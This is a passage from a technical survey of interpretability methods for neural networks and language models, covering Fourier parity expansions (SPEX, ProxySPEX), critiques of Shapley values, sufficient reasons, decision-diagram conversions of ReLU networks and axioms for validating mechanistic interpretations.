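and report the sets with the largest weights. As before, χ_T(S) is 1 if S contains an even number of the features in T, and −1 if it contains an odd number. *SPEX* introduces an algorithm of the same name that does this for texts of more than 1,000 words. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score single words give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", while SPEX reports the two words as a pair.

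Each weight β_T is the average of v(S)·χ_T(S) over all sets S, so the full list of weights satisfies the linearity axiom, but the shortened list does not. For example, if we report only weights above 1, a parity with a weight of 0.6 in each of two models is missing from both explanations but appears in the explanation of their sum with a weight of 1.2.

### Which functions have short expansions

The length of an explanation depends on which terms we allow. The table shows how many terms, excluding the constant, an exact expansion needs for each of several masked games on ten features.

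| Masked game | Parities (Fourier) | Joint terms (Möbius) |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all ten | 1 | 1,023 |
| AND of all ten | 1,023 | 1 |
| OR of all ten | 1,023 | 1,023 |
| Sum of the ten features | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of five ANDs, each of two features | 15 | 5 |

The AND of n features is the product of n factors (1 − χᵢ)/2. Multiplying it out gives 2ⁿ parities, including the constant, each with a weight of size 1/2ⁿ. Over random masks that keep each feature with probability one half, different parities are uncorrelated, so each non-constant term contributes its squared weight to the output's variance. For the AND of ten features, the 1,023 non-constant terms contribute equally, and the best explanation with 100 terms captures only about 10% of the variance.

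An AND of only a few features needs far fewer parities. Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause (2024) prove in *SHAP values via sparse Fourier representation* that a sum of functions has a short expansion if each function uses only a few features. A function of k features contributes at most 2ᵏ parities, so a sum of twenty functions of three words each needs at most 160, however long the text is. A short sum of parities can therefore represent a few joint effects of any kind if each involves few features, but it can represent a joint effect of many features only if that effect resembles parity.

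### How SPEX finds the terms

A text of 1,000 words has more than eight trillion sets of five words, too many to check one by one. SPEX finds the large weights by running the model a limited number of times, each time with some words of the text replaced by a placeholder. For a classifier, the output is the score of one class. For generated text, it is a measure of how likely the model is to produce its original answer.

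1. SPEX draws eight random masks and combines them in all 2⁸ = 256 possible ways. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs sorts all parities into 256 buckets. Parities that agree on all 256 masks fall into the same bucket, and the value of a bucket is the sum of their weights. For instance, if these masks always hide "never" and "fails" together, the parity of "never" alone and the parity of "fails" alone share a bucket. If a bucket contains only one large weight, its value is close to that weight, but we don't yet know which parity the weight belongs to.
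2. To find out, SPEX repeats the 256 masks after switching a fixed group of words, so that hidden words in the group reappear and visible ones disappear. This reverses the sign of a parity if it contains an odd number of words from the group. For the pair "never" and "fails", switching "never" alone reverses the sign, and switching both words does not.
3. SPEX does all this with three independent families of masks. Two large terms that share a bucket in one family will usually be in different buckets in another. After identifying a term, SPEX subtracts it from its bucket in every family, which may leave another bucket with a single large term. It continues until it finds no more.

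Switching words one at a time would take 1,000 repetitions for a text of 1,000 words. SPEX instead takes its groups from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code. For a text of this length, about 50 groups are enough to identify any set of up to five words. The code can also correct wrong signs, as long as the words and wrong signs total no more than five. For example, it can recover a set of three words even if two of the signs are wrong.

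For a text of 467 to 973 words, SPEX takes 3 × 256 × 51 = 39,168 model calls, where the 51 is 50 groups plus one unswitched run. For 12 to 36 features it takes 21,504. Testing every possible mask takes fewer calls than that for inputs of up to 14 features, so SPEX saves model calls only on longer inputs.

The procedure works only if few terms matter. If thousands of weights are about equally large, nearly every bucket mixes several of them and the decoding fails. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) gives evidence that few terms matter in language models. It measured interactions in these models and found that the vast majority were close to zero.

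Kang, Erginbas and colleagues had earlier used a similar search to find large Möbius weights, but *SPEX* reports that their algorithm fails in practice because it amplifies noise. A Möbius weight for k features is a sum of 2ᵏ outputs with alternating signs, so errors of size ε in the outputs can add up to 2ᵏ·ε, whereas a Fourier weight is an average of outputs, so its error is at most ε.

### Faithfulness on short and long texts

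The SPEX experiments cover three tasks. In the first, a small classifier, DistilBERT, rates film reviews, and the features are words. The other two, HotpotQA and DROP, use Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. HotpotQA questions require information from several Wikipedia articles, and the features are sentences. DROP questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic over a paragraph, and the features are words.

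The main measure is faithfulness, the share of the variance in the model's outputs that an explanation predicts on 10,000 new random masks. A perfect explanation scores 1, and one that always predicts the average output scores 0. The additive and pairwise fits in the table, known as Banzhaf and Faith-Banzhaf values, are least-squares fits to the model's outputs on random masks. Cells are blank where the pairwise fit required too much computation.

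| Task and number of features | Model calls | SPEX | Additive fit | Pairwise fit | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 16,000–22,000 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.62 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.90 | −0.25 |
| Reviews, 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 | | −6.77 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 | | −17.31 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | 22,000–28,000 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.07 |
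| DROP, 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.48 | 0.44 | | −5.29 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 22,000–28,000 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 | | −0.31 |

The SHAP column makes SPEX look better than it should. Shapley values must sum to the change in output between the fully masked and the full text, but they need not predict the output when half the words are missing. The additive fit is the fairer comparison. SPEX beats it in every row, but by only 0.04 for DROP paragraphs of 256 to 511 words. Where the pairwise fit is feasible, it scores close to SPEX, and slightly higher for HotpotQA. The main advantage of SPEX is that it still runs when there are too many pairs to fit.

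The explanations are short, averaging 370 terms for the shortest reviews and 82 for the longest. Each term contains at most five words, so 82 terms can mention at most 410 words, and most words of a 1,000-word review appear in none of them. But these counts partly reflect the method, because the number of buckets stays at 256 per family as the text grows, and many small weights may be lost in the noise. For the longest reviews, the explanation leaves 29% of the variance unexplained.

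### Boosted trees in ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of model calls per explanation are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* reduces the number about tenfold by using the tendency of large terms to be nested. If the parity of three words has a large weight, the parities of pairs of those words usually do too. *ProxySPEX* measures this tendency by fitting SPEX to 20 inputs each from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, taking the largest terms, and removing one feature at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest terms.

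ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks and trains boosted decision trees to predict its outputs. Boosting adds small trees one after another, each of which corrects the errors of the previous ones. The trees have an exact Fourier expansion that is easy to compute. If a tree splits on feature i, its output is

½ · (1 + χᵢ) · (output of the branch without i) + ½ · (1 − χᵢ) · (output of the branch with i),

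and the same rule applies to each branch in turn. For a tree that returns 1 only if features 1 and 2 are both present, this gives ¼ · (1 − χ₁ − χ₂ + χ₁₂), the expansion of AND. The expansion of the ensemble is the sum of the expansions of its trees. ProxySPEX keeps the largest terms, of which about 200 are enough to preserve the faithfulness, and can refit their weights to the original outputs.

For n features, the experiments used 2·n·log₂n to 8·n·log₂n model calls, or roughly 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. Across four data sets with 60 to 512 features, ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than a sparse additive fit. SPEX was competitive with the additive fit only when the number of model calls was near the upper end of its range. In total computing time, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX on film reviews and five times as fast on captioned images.

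The same method applies to parts of a model. In one test, the features were the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the output was the model's accuracy on history questions. ProxySPEX selected which heads to keep using 5,000 random sets of heads. The pruned models answered new questions more accurately than models pruned with an additive fit.

This approach fails on a lone parity. Trees are built one split at a time, and for a parity of five features, the first four splits do nothing to improve the prediction, so the algorithm has no basis for choosing them. A nested function such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is much easier, because splitting on x₁ helps immediately and makes the next split useful. The ProxySPEX paper confirmed this with a synthetic function made of ten random parities of order five with no smaller terms, on which the boosted trees did badly. Users can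 detect such a failure because predictions on new masks will be poor, whereas Shapley values give no comparable warning.

### From parities back to Shapley values

FourierSHAP, the algorithm of Gorji and colleagues, expands the model once over all its binary inputs, then uses that expansion to compute Shapley values for as many inputs as the user wants. SPEX and ProxySPEX instead expand the masked game of one input, so each new text requires new model calls.

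The second stage uses the scores of a single parity, which we worked out earlier. Linearity lets FourierSHAP multiply each parity's scores by its weight, add the results over all parities and average over the background distribution. The number of steps is proportional to the product of the numbers of features, reference inputs and terms. With 236 features, 100 references and 1,000 terms, this takes about 24 million simple steps instead of a sum over 2²³⁶ sets.

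Gorji and colleagues tested FourierSHAP on three protein datasets and one dataset on tuning graphics processors, with 13 to 236 features, but not on language models. After the one-time expansion, it was 10 to 10,000 times as fast as a variant of KernelSHAP. In *SHAP zero Explains Biological Sequence Models with Near-zero Marginal Cost for Future Queries*, Tsui, Musharaf and colleagues (2025) also reduce the computation needed to explain further inputs to models of biological sequences.

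FourierSHAP performs worse when it has to explain a single game with a limited number of model calls. In the 2026 comparison of eleven estimators by Fumagalli and colleagues, it had the worst average rank, 9.12. Its mean squared error on a sentiment classifier was 0.019, compared with 0.000046 for OddSHAP, which uses ProxySPEX to select its odd-order terms. One reason is that if a game has no exact short expansion, the Shapley values of a short expansion may not approach the game's, even with unlimited data. The comparison does not measure the advantage of reusing one expansion for many inputs.

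### How parity-like are language models?

The SPEX experiments included additive fits and fits with terms up to order two, three and four. Parities of different orders are uncorrelated on random masks, so the increase in faithfulness from adding an order estimates that order's share of the variance. The table gives these estimates for the shortest inputs, where the model calls cover most or all of the possible masks.

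| Order of the parities | Film reviews, 8–15 words | HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 38% |
| 2 | 12% | 25% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 4 | 1% | 7% |
| 5 and above | under 1% | 16% |

The sentiment classifier is close to additive on short reviews, but the question-answering model is not. Orders above four account for 16% of its variance, and orders two and four, which have no effect on Shapley values, account for another 32%. Still, neither model resembles a pure parity of all its features, which would have zeros in the first four rows.

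We know less about longer texts. *SPEX* reports that most of the terms it finds have an order below five, but its decoder cannot return a term with more than five features, so a parity of twenty words would be part of the unexplained variance. The evidence that large terms are nested also comes from SPEX fits, so it has the same limitation.

There are theoretical reasons to expect parities of low order. Gorji and colleagues review work showing that low-order parities dominate a very wide, fully connected network with random initial weights, and that training tends to preserve this bias. Language models today are transformers, and Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that transformers whose output is sensitive to many input positions occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. A small change in the weights of such a transformer destroys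 the function it computes, so training is unlikely to find that function. Parity is the extreme case because its output is sensitive to every position, and the difficulty grows with the length of the input.

The nested terms in the ProxySPEX experiments are consistent with theories of what training favors, since a joint effect that builds on smaller ones is easier to learn step by step. But these theories allow exceptions. A network can learn parity on short inputs, and a designer can set the weights by hand to compute it.

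### Stable scores or blind scores

If high-order terms are small, we might leave them out when computing Shapley values. Morales (2025), in *SHAP Values through General Fourier Representations*, bounds the resulting error. He expands the model over inputs that follow the same distribution as the absent features, which must be independent of each other. For uniform binary inputs coded as −1 and 1, with c_T as the weight of the parity of T and χ_T(x) as the product of the inputs in T, his formula is

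φᵢ = the sum of c_T · χ_T(x) / |T| over all sets T that contain i.

Even-order terms count here because the expansion is of the model, not the masked game. Each term is divided equally among its features, just as each feature gets a score of f(x)/n for parity with a uniform background.

Dropping some of the terms changes φᵢ by at most the product of two factors. The first is the square root of the sum of 1/|T|² over the dropped terms that contain i. The second is the square root of the sum of c_T² over all dropped terms, which measures how much the model's output changes on average. Morales concludes that high-order terms typically have little effect on the scores. He also reports that high-frequency components have a negligible impact in neural networks with continuous inputs.

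This can be seen as an advantage of the scores when the terms dropped from the expansion contribute little to the model's output. Small, rapid fluctuations in a model are often noise, and an explanation that changed with each of them would be of little use. A user can also compute the scores from a short expansion and ignore the remaining terms.

However, the scores can also barely move when the dropped term is large. Consider the model

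h(x) = x₁ + x₁·x₂·…·x₂₀.

Dropping the parity removes half of the variance of h but changes each of the twenty scores by only 1/20. These changes add up to 1, as completeness requires. At an input of all ones, x₁ scores 1.05 and the other features score 0.05 each. Flipping x₂ lowers the output from 2 to 0, a change forty times the score of x₂, and no individual score shows that x₂ can have such a large effect.

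The same two readings apply to continuous inputs. Adding 0.01·sin(1000·x₁) to a model changes the Shapley value of x₁ by at most 0.02, but changes the slope by up to 10. Someone can ignore the added term when estimating the size of the output, but not when predicting whether a small increase in x₁ will raise the output.

The reading that applies to a given model depends on the variance of the dropped terms, which we can estimate from new masks or inputs. The general bound is often too loose to settle the question. With 20 binary features, dropping all terms above order five makes the first factor about 73, so the second factor would have to be below 0.00014 to guarantee that no score changes by more than 0.01.

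### Masking a parity problem

A pure parity needs only one term if masking a bit flips it. SPEX and ProxySPEX instead replace hidden words with a placeholder. Suppose a language model correctly reports whether a string of 20 binary digits has an odd number of ones, but gives the same neutral output whenever a digit is hidden. Its output as a function of the mask is then constant except when all 20 digits are visible. This function is an AND of 20 features, so its expansion needs more than a million parities, each with a weight of about one millionth. A set of 10,000 random masks has only a 1% chance of including the full string. All other masks produce the same output, so a constant explanation would predict them perfectly.

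So the placeholder can turn the easiest function for a Fourier explanation into the hardest. The effect also makes the faithfulness measure less reliable, since it tests explanations on texts with about half their words missing. A model's behavior on such texts may be a poor guide to its behavior on complete ones.

The proportion of hidden features also matters. As Ferrere and colleagues point out, the standard Fourier expansion assumes that all binary configurations are equally likely, and a different distribution requires different terms. For the AND of ten features, the best additive function explains 1% of the variance if random masks keep each feature with probability 0.5, and 59% if they keep each with probability 0.9. For a parity of ten features, where masking a feature reverses its bit, the figures are 0% and 7%. We therefore can't say how parity-like a model is without specifying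 how the masks are drawn.

### What a reader can do with a parity

Even a short, faithful list of parities can be hard to interpret. If the parity of "never" and "fails" has a weight of 0.5, it adds 0.5 to the output when both words are present or both are missing, and subtracts 0.5 when only one is missing. People are more likely to think about the effect of having both words present, which is an AND.

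We can convert the parities into Möbius terms, which are more familiar, but this can make the explanation longer and less accurate. The weight of the AND of a set T is (−2)^|T| times the sum of β_U over all sets U that contain T. A single parity of order five therefore becomes 32 terms, including the constant, and the largest weight is 32 times the original in magnitude. An error of 0.01 in the parity's weight becomes an error of 0.32 in the weight of the five-word AND.

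Readers may have to add a lot of interpretation to an interaction, as an example from *SPEX* shows. GPT-4o mini received a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever may strain the user's muscles. When asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever". *SPEX* suggests that the model may be overfitted to the original puzzle. This is plausible, but the interaction only describes how the output changes as combinations of these four words are removed.

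Llama 3.2 3B-Instruct, which answered the same question correctly 11.8% of the time, allowed a more direct test. SPEX gave negative first-order weights to many words in the last sentence, which is about the muscle strain. Removing that sentence raised the accuracy to 20.8%, even though the sentence gives an extra reason not to pull the lever. The experiment supports the explanation, and its result is easy to understand without parities.

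HotpotQA's annotators had marked the sentences needed to answer each question, so the researchers could compare the terms with human judgments. SPEX recovered more of these sentences than third-order Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf. In one example with 128 sentences, its most important third-order term consisted of exactly the three marked sentences. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that the annotations are flat lists, whereas SPEX returns Boolean interactions. The overlap shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but not whether the model needs all three, can substitute one for another, or responds to whether an odd number of them is missing.

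## Explaining a parity network by its procedure or by logical reasons

Anyone can compute the parity of 20 bits with a two-state procedure. It starts in the state "even", reads the bits one at a time, switches state at every 1, and reports the final state. This procedure determines the output for all 1,048,576 inputs. With a uniform background, the 20 Shapley values are all 0.05 or all −0.05, and nobody could work out the procedure from them. Instead of scoring inputs, some explanations therefore list the input values that fix the output, rewrite the network as a set of rules, or describe the algorithm it has learned.

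### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for a decision is a set of the input's feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are, and that would not guarantee it if any value were removed. Shih, Choi and Darwiche introduced the idea in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2018). In their model of university admissions, a poor entrance exam and a poor grade average are together enough for rejection. Darwiche and Hirth defined the term in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), and *Logic for Explainable AI* (2023) notes that other researchers call it an abductive explanation.

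*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) gives the example of a function that returns A if C is 1 and B if C is 0. When A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, the output is 1, and there are two sufficient reasons for it. One is B = 1 and C = 0, because the function then returns B. The other is A = 1 and B = 1, because the function then returns 1 whatever C is.

Sufficient reasons can settle questions about discrimination. In another example from the same paper, an applicant called Robin is admitted for five sufficient reasons. Two of them contain no protected feature, so changing Robin's protected features cannot change the decision. The decision on a second applicant, Scott, has four sufficient reasons, and all of them contain a protected feature. His other features are therefore not enough to fix the decision, and some change to his protected features alone would reverse it. Shapley values can miss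 this kind of dependence. In the earlier admissions example, sex and department both scored 0 for a woman whom the university would have admitted if she had been a man, even though the only sufficient reason for her rejection consists of those two features.

For parity, the only sufficient reason is the whole input, since flipping any omitted bit reverses the output. Every odd input therefore has its own reason. The table counts the distinct reasons over all inputs for three 20-bit functions.

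| Function | Reasons for output 1 | Reasons for output 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | 524,288, with 20 values each | 524,288, with 20 values each |
| AND | 1, with 20 values | 20, with 1 value each |
| Majority (at least 11 ones) | 167,960, with 11 values each | 184,756, with 10 values each |

A single decision can also have a huge number of reasons. For an input of 20 ones, all 167,960 reasons for a majority apply at once. Each parity decision has only one reason, which repeats the input. When every input is one, AND has the same reason, so the reason for one decision cannot distinguish the two functions. The reasons for all inputs together define parity, but they are as long as a table of its outputs. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) acknowledges the general criticism that reasons can become too large to comprehend.

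That paper shortens the reasons by ruling out inputs that cannot occur. In the earlier example with a redundant bit, the outcome was the parity of x₁ and x₂, and x₃ was a copy of x₁. If we allow only inputs where x₃ equals x₁, either the values of x₁ and x₂ or the values of x₃ and x₂ are enough to determine the outcome. A reader can see from this that x₁ and x₃ can replace each other, which neither leave-one-covariate-out importance nor the profiles of unique, redundant and synergistic contributions could show.

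### The case against Shapley scores

Huang and Marques-Silva use these reasons to criticize Shapley values. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), they call a feature relevant if it occurs in at least one sufficient reason for the decision, and irrelevant otherwise. They point out in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) that an irrelevant feature also occurs in no contrastive explanation. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose change can alter the output. For parity, each bit is a contrastive explanation by itself.

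*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) lists cases in which relevant features have a Shapley value of 0 and irrelevant features have a nonzero value. Both faults can occur together in a model with only two binary features.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At the input (1, 0), x₁ = 1 fixes the output at 1, so x₂ is irrelevant. With a uniform background, the masked game has value 1.5 for the empty set, 1 for x₁, 0.5 for x₂ and 1 for both. The Shapley value of x₁ is (−0.5 + 0.5)/2 = 0, and that of x₂ is (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. A user who ranked the features by the absolute value of their scores would put x₂ first, even though it is irrelevant.

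The two authors conclude that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" as explanations because the formula counts sets of features that should be ignored. In the example, x₂ contributes nothing once x₁ is present, and its whole score comes from the set without x₁. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports similar faults in publicly available decision trees and decision diagrams, and leaves single baselines for later work. The problem also occurs with single baselines. For x₁ OR x₂ at (1, 0) with baseline (0, 1), the scores are ½ and −½, although only x₁ is relevant.

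These examples refute the idea that a larger score means a feature does more to determine the decision. They do not show that the scores are wrong as shares of a difference from the reference. An irrelevant feature can still affect the model's output. In the example, x₂ moves the output between 0 and 4 when x₁ is 0, as it is in half of the reference inputs. Also, a feature is either relevant or not, so relevance cannot rank the features of an additive model in which every feature is relevant.

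*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* mentions that some researchers have responded by combining the two approaches. One way is to define a game that assigns 1 to a set of features if their values fix the output and 0 otherwise. In the two-feature example, the Shapley values of this game are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, as the critics would want. These values are not linear in the model, because a function and its negative get the same scores. For parity, only the full set fixes the output, so each of the n inputs scores 1/n.

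### Turning a network into a decision diagram

*Towards rigorous understanding of neural networks via semantics-preserving transformations* (Schlüter, Nolte and colleagues, 2023) converts a whole ReLU network into an equivalent decision diagram called a typed affine decision structure. Each decision tests a linear inequality in the inputs, and each leaf contains a linear function, possibly with a constant term.

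Their main example is a network for a continuous version of XOR, with inputs x and y between 0 and 1. It computes

|x − y| = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x),

which equals XOR at the four corners. The conversion runs the network on the symbols x and y instead of numbers. At every ReLU unit the calculation splits in two. On one branch the unit's input is at least 0 and passes through unchanged, and on the other it is negative and becomes 0. The method records the condition for each branch and works out the remaining linear function.

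| Unit for x − y | Unit for y − x | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| passes | blocks | x > y | x − y |
| blocks | passes | x < y | y − x |
| passes | passes | x = y | 0 |
| blocks | blocks | impossible | – |

Removing the impossible case and merging the case x = y with a neighbour gives a diagram with one decision and two leaves. At the input (1, 0) with baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients scores x at 1 and y at 0. From the leaf x − y, we can also see that raising y lowers the output by the same amount as long as x stays above y.

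The diagrams also show how the bent models from the impossibility proof behave near a given input. In the first model, the feature gets an attribution score of 5 at x = 1, but the diagram has the leaf x − 1 for x ≥ 0.9 and the leaf 49x/9 − 5 below that. A reader can therefore see that the slope at x = 1 is 1, which gives the effect of a small increase there.

This form of explanation is compatible with linearity. Schlüter and colleagues show that adding diagrams and multiplying them by constants produces a diagram that represents the same combination of the networks. However, the sum of two diagrams can have as many nodes as the product of their sizes. Linearity loses no information here because the diagram keeps the whole function instead of condensing it into one number per input.

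Subtracting one diagram from another shows where two networks disagree. Schlüter and colleagues trained two networks on continuous XOR, and the first came within 0.1 of the correct value at every corner. Between the corners, the two networks differed most near the centre of the square, by more than 0.3 in eight small regions. When the researchers rounded the outputs to 0 or 1, the networks agreed at the centre and disagreed mainly near the borders between the classes.

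### How the diagrams grow

A network with k ReLU units has up to 2ᵏ combinations of passing and blocking units, so a diagram can be exponentially larger than its network. *Local Linearity of ReLU Neural Networks* (Sattelberg, 2026) reviews bounds on the number of linear pieces. The maximum number typically grows polynomially with a network's width and exponentially with its depth.

A parity network can have a small diagram. The earlier zigzag network, extended to 20 inputs, uses 19 units to join 21 points with 20 straight lines. Only 20 of the 524,288 combinations of active and inactive units can occur, so 20 leaves are enough. The diagram can be this small because its decisions may test the sum of all the inputs.

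A decision tree that tests one bit at a time needs 1,048,576 leaves for the same function. But most of its branches are identical, and merging them leaves 39 nodes, one for the first bit and two for each later bit. The two nodes stand for "even so far" and "odd so far", as in the two-state procedure from the beginning, so the merged diagram is both exact and readable as a procedure.

A trained network is unlikely to be this simple. Sattelberg trained networks of several sizes on all Boolean functions of four inputs and found that the smallest possible networks rarely succeeded. He also pruned larger networks trained on parity, but had difficulty identifying a minimal network inside them. Schlüter and colleagues also needed a much larger network for training than the two-unit network they wrote by hand.

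Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023) say in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures* that a complete diagram is infeasible even for medium-sized networks. To check whether small changes to a handwritten digit could change a network's answer, they restricted the diagram to the neighbourhood of one image and compressed the 784 pixels into a few combined features. If the network still reads all the pixels, this check covers only some of the possible changes. A guarantee for all of them requires a network that takes the compressed image as input, which makes it slightly less accurate. The guarantee then applies to this new network rather than the original, as it did with Sum-of-Parts.

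### When a description of the algorithm is valid

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and activations to find the algorithm it implements. They have often judged the results informally. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes axioms for deciding when a description of that algorithm is valid.

The network is divided into successive components, and the description into the same number of steps. One translation turns the network's activations into the description's symbols, and another turns symbols back into activations. Four axioms each limit an error rate ε on inputs drawn from a chosen distribution.

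| | The internal states must match | The network's final output must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| All steps so far | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |
| One step alone | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |

For the left column, an analyst runs the description and compares its symbols with the translated activations. For the right column, they replace part of the network with the matching part of the description, translate the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network.

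Testing single steps is not enough because errors accumulate. Suppose a network reads 20 bits in turn and, at each bit, has an independent 1% chance of changing state differently from the two-state procedure. The final states then differ in about 17% of cases.

Attribution axioms constrain a rule for producing scores. Shapley values satisfy linearity and completeness for every model, so confirming that they do reveals nothing about a particular network. The axioms of Palumbo and colleagues instead apply to a description of a particular network, and that description can fail them. More than one description can satisfy these axioms. The axioms also do not address whether people can understand a description, which Palumbo and colleagues consider subjective and hard to formalize. A program that repeated the network's arithmetic in rounded numbers could satisfy the axioms without explaining anything.

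### A transformer that checks every assignment

Palumbo and colleagues tested their axioms on a small two-block transformer that classified logical formulas as satisfiable or not. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes it true. The formulas were 2-SAT problems with ten clauses and up to five variables. Each clause requires at least one of two conditions, such as "x₀ is true or x₁ is false". The network was 99.76% accurate on new formulas.

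The first block parses the formula. At the second condition of each clause, attention went mainly to the two conditions in that clause, which suggests that the block stores the clause there. The second block evaluates the formula. Only 34 of its 512 hidden neurons had a noticeable effect on the answer, and all of them pushed it towards "satisfiable". Each of the 34 responds to formulas that certain assignments satisfy, and one strongly active neuron is enough to produce the answer "satisfiable". The network in effect checks all 32 possible assignments of the five variables.

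The parser passed the comparison of states with no mismatches when the order of the two conditions in a clause was ignored. Replacing the parser with the description changed the final answer for up to 4.2% of formulas. The researchers compared two descriptions of the neurons. The simple one lists the assignments that activate each neuron. The detailed one uses decision trees, which can also represent assignments that make a neuron less active. The table gives upper limits on the error rates, with 95% confidence.

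| Check | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted pattern of active neurons is wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacing everything up to these neurons changes the answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |
| The same replacement, with activations set no higher than the threshold | 13.5% | 24.9% |

The simple lists predict the network's internal states less accurately but preserve its answer better, so a test of outputs alone would have favoured them. The last row shows how much the result depends on the translation back into activations. A neuron counted as active above 0.5, but Palumbo and colleagues had to set active neurons to 2 for the replacement to work reliably.

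### Addition modulo 113, and modulo 2

Transformers seldom learn parity on long inputs through training, but they do learn a closely related task, modular addition. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-block transformer to compute the remainder of a + b after division by 113, and recovered the three-step algorithm it had learned. Palumbo and colleagues later tested that algorithm.

1. The network represents a and b by the sines and cosines of wₖa and wₖb, where wₖ = 2πk/113, for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
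2. It combines them into the cosine and sine of wₖ(a + b) with trigonometric identities such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)·cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)·sin(wₖb).
3. For each possible answer c, it adds up cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the five values of k and chooses the c with the largest total.

All five cosines equal 1 at the correct answer. With only one value of k, some wrong answers would reach 0.998, so the other values help separate the correct answer from the wrong ones.

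The parity of two bits is their sum modulo 2. With this modulus and k = 1, w is π, so all the sines are zero and cos(πa) is 1 for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1. The identity in the second step then reduces to the product of the two coded bits, which is the Fourier form of XOR.

Attribution scores obscure this algorithm as much as they obscure parity. Suppose the output we explain is 1 if the answer is 17 and 0 otherwise, and the background is uniform. Knowing only a or only b leaves all 113 answers equally likely, so whenever a and b sum to 17 modulo 113, each has a Shapley value of 56/113.

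The algorithm of Nanda and colleagues satisfied all four axioms with no mismatches, but only under a lenient definition of matching states. For the second step, Palumbo and colleagues counted two states as equal if they had the same effect on the final answer. When they compared the values rounded to one decimal place, the states never matched. Some mismatches under the stricter comparison may not matter, but the lenient one can hide real differences in how the network calculates.

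*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports a similar Fourier algorithm in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another. But *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found several algorithms in networks trained on modular addition, and some networks ran several copies of one algorithm in parallel. A correct description has to differ between networks that calculate differently, so it would be a mistake here to require implementation invariance, the rule that networks with equal outputs get equal scores.

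### Access, labour and new inputs

Direct querying needs only a model's outputs. For parity on 20 bits, it finds the sufficient reason in 21 evaluations, one for the original input and one for each single-bit flip. If every flip changes the output, every sufficient reason must include all 20 bits. Proving that a smaller set of values is sufficient is harder. With ten bits free to vary, it requires checking 1,024 inputs or reasoning from the model's internal structure. Decision diagrams and mechanistic descriptions always require the weights.

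Mechanistic descriptions also take skilled work. For the 2-SAT network, the researchers studied attention patterns, traced the effect of each neuron and fitted decision trees to 34 neurons, even though the network had only two blocks and they knew the problem's solution in advance. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) describe the search for interpretations as often ad hoc and difficult to scale. They propose a method for estimating whether two networks share an interpretation without first writing it down, which could save some of this work.

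A description that satisfies the axioms may also fail on new kinds of input, because the axioms apply only to a chosen input distribution. The 2-SAT results apply to formulas with at most five variables, and a formula with six would require 64 assignments.

Suppose a network receives 40 bits but trains only on strings with at most 20 ones. Its first component counts the ones, and its second applies a zigzag function to the count to produce the output. An analyst might describe the first component as computing "even" or "odd" and the second as reporting the result. Suppose the analyst's translation maps even counts to "even" and odd counts to "odd", and maps the two words back to counts of 0 and 1. The description then satisfies all four axioms without error on the training distribution. But the translation computes the parity from the count, a step the analyst attributed to the first component.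 Palumbo and colleagues mention a similar worry about probes, which are small models trained to detect a feature in a network's activations and may learn to compute the feature themselves.

For a string with 21 ones, the network's zigzag continues along its last line and returns 3 instead of the correct −1. The two-state procedure returns −1, so one such string is enough to refute the description of the network as following that procedure.
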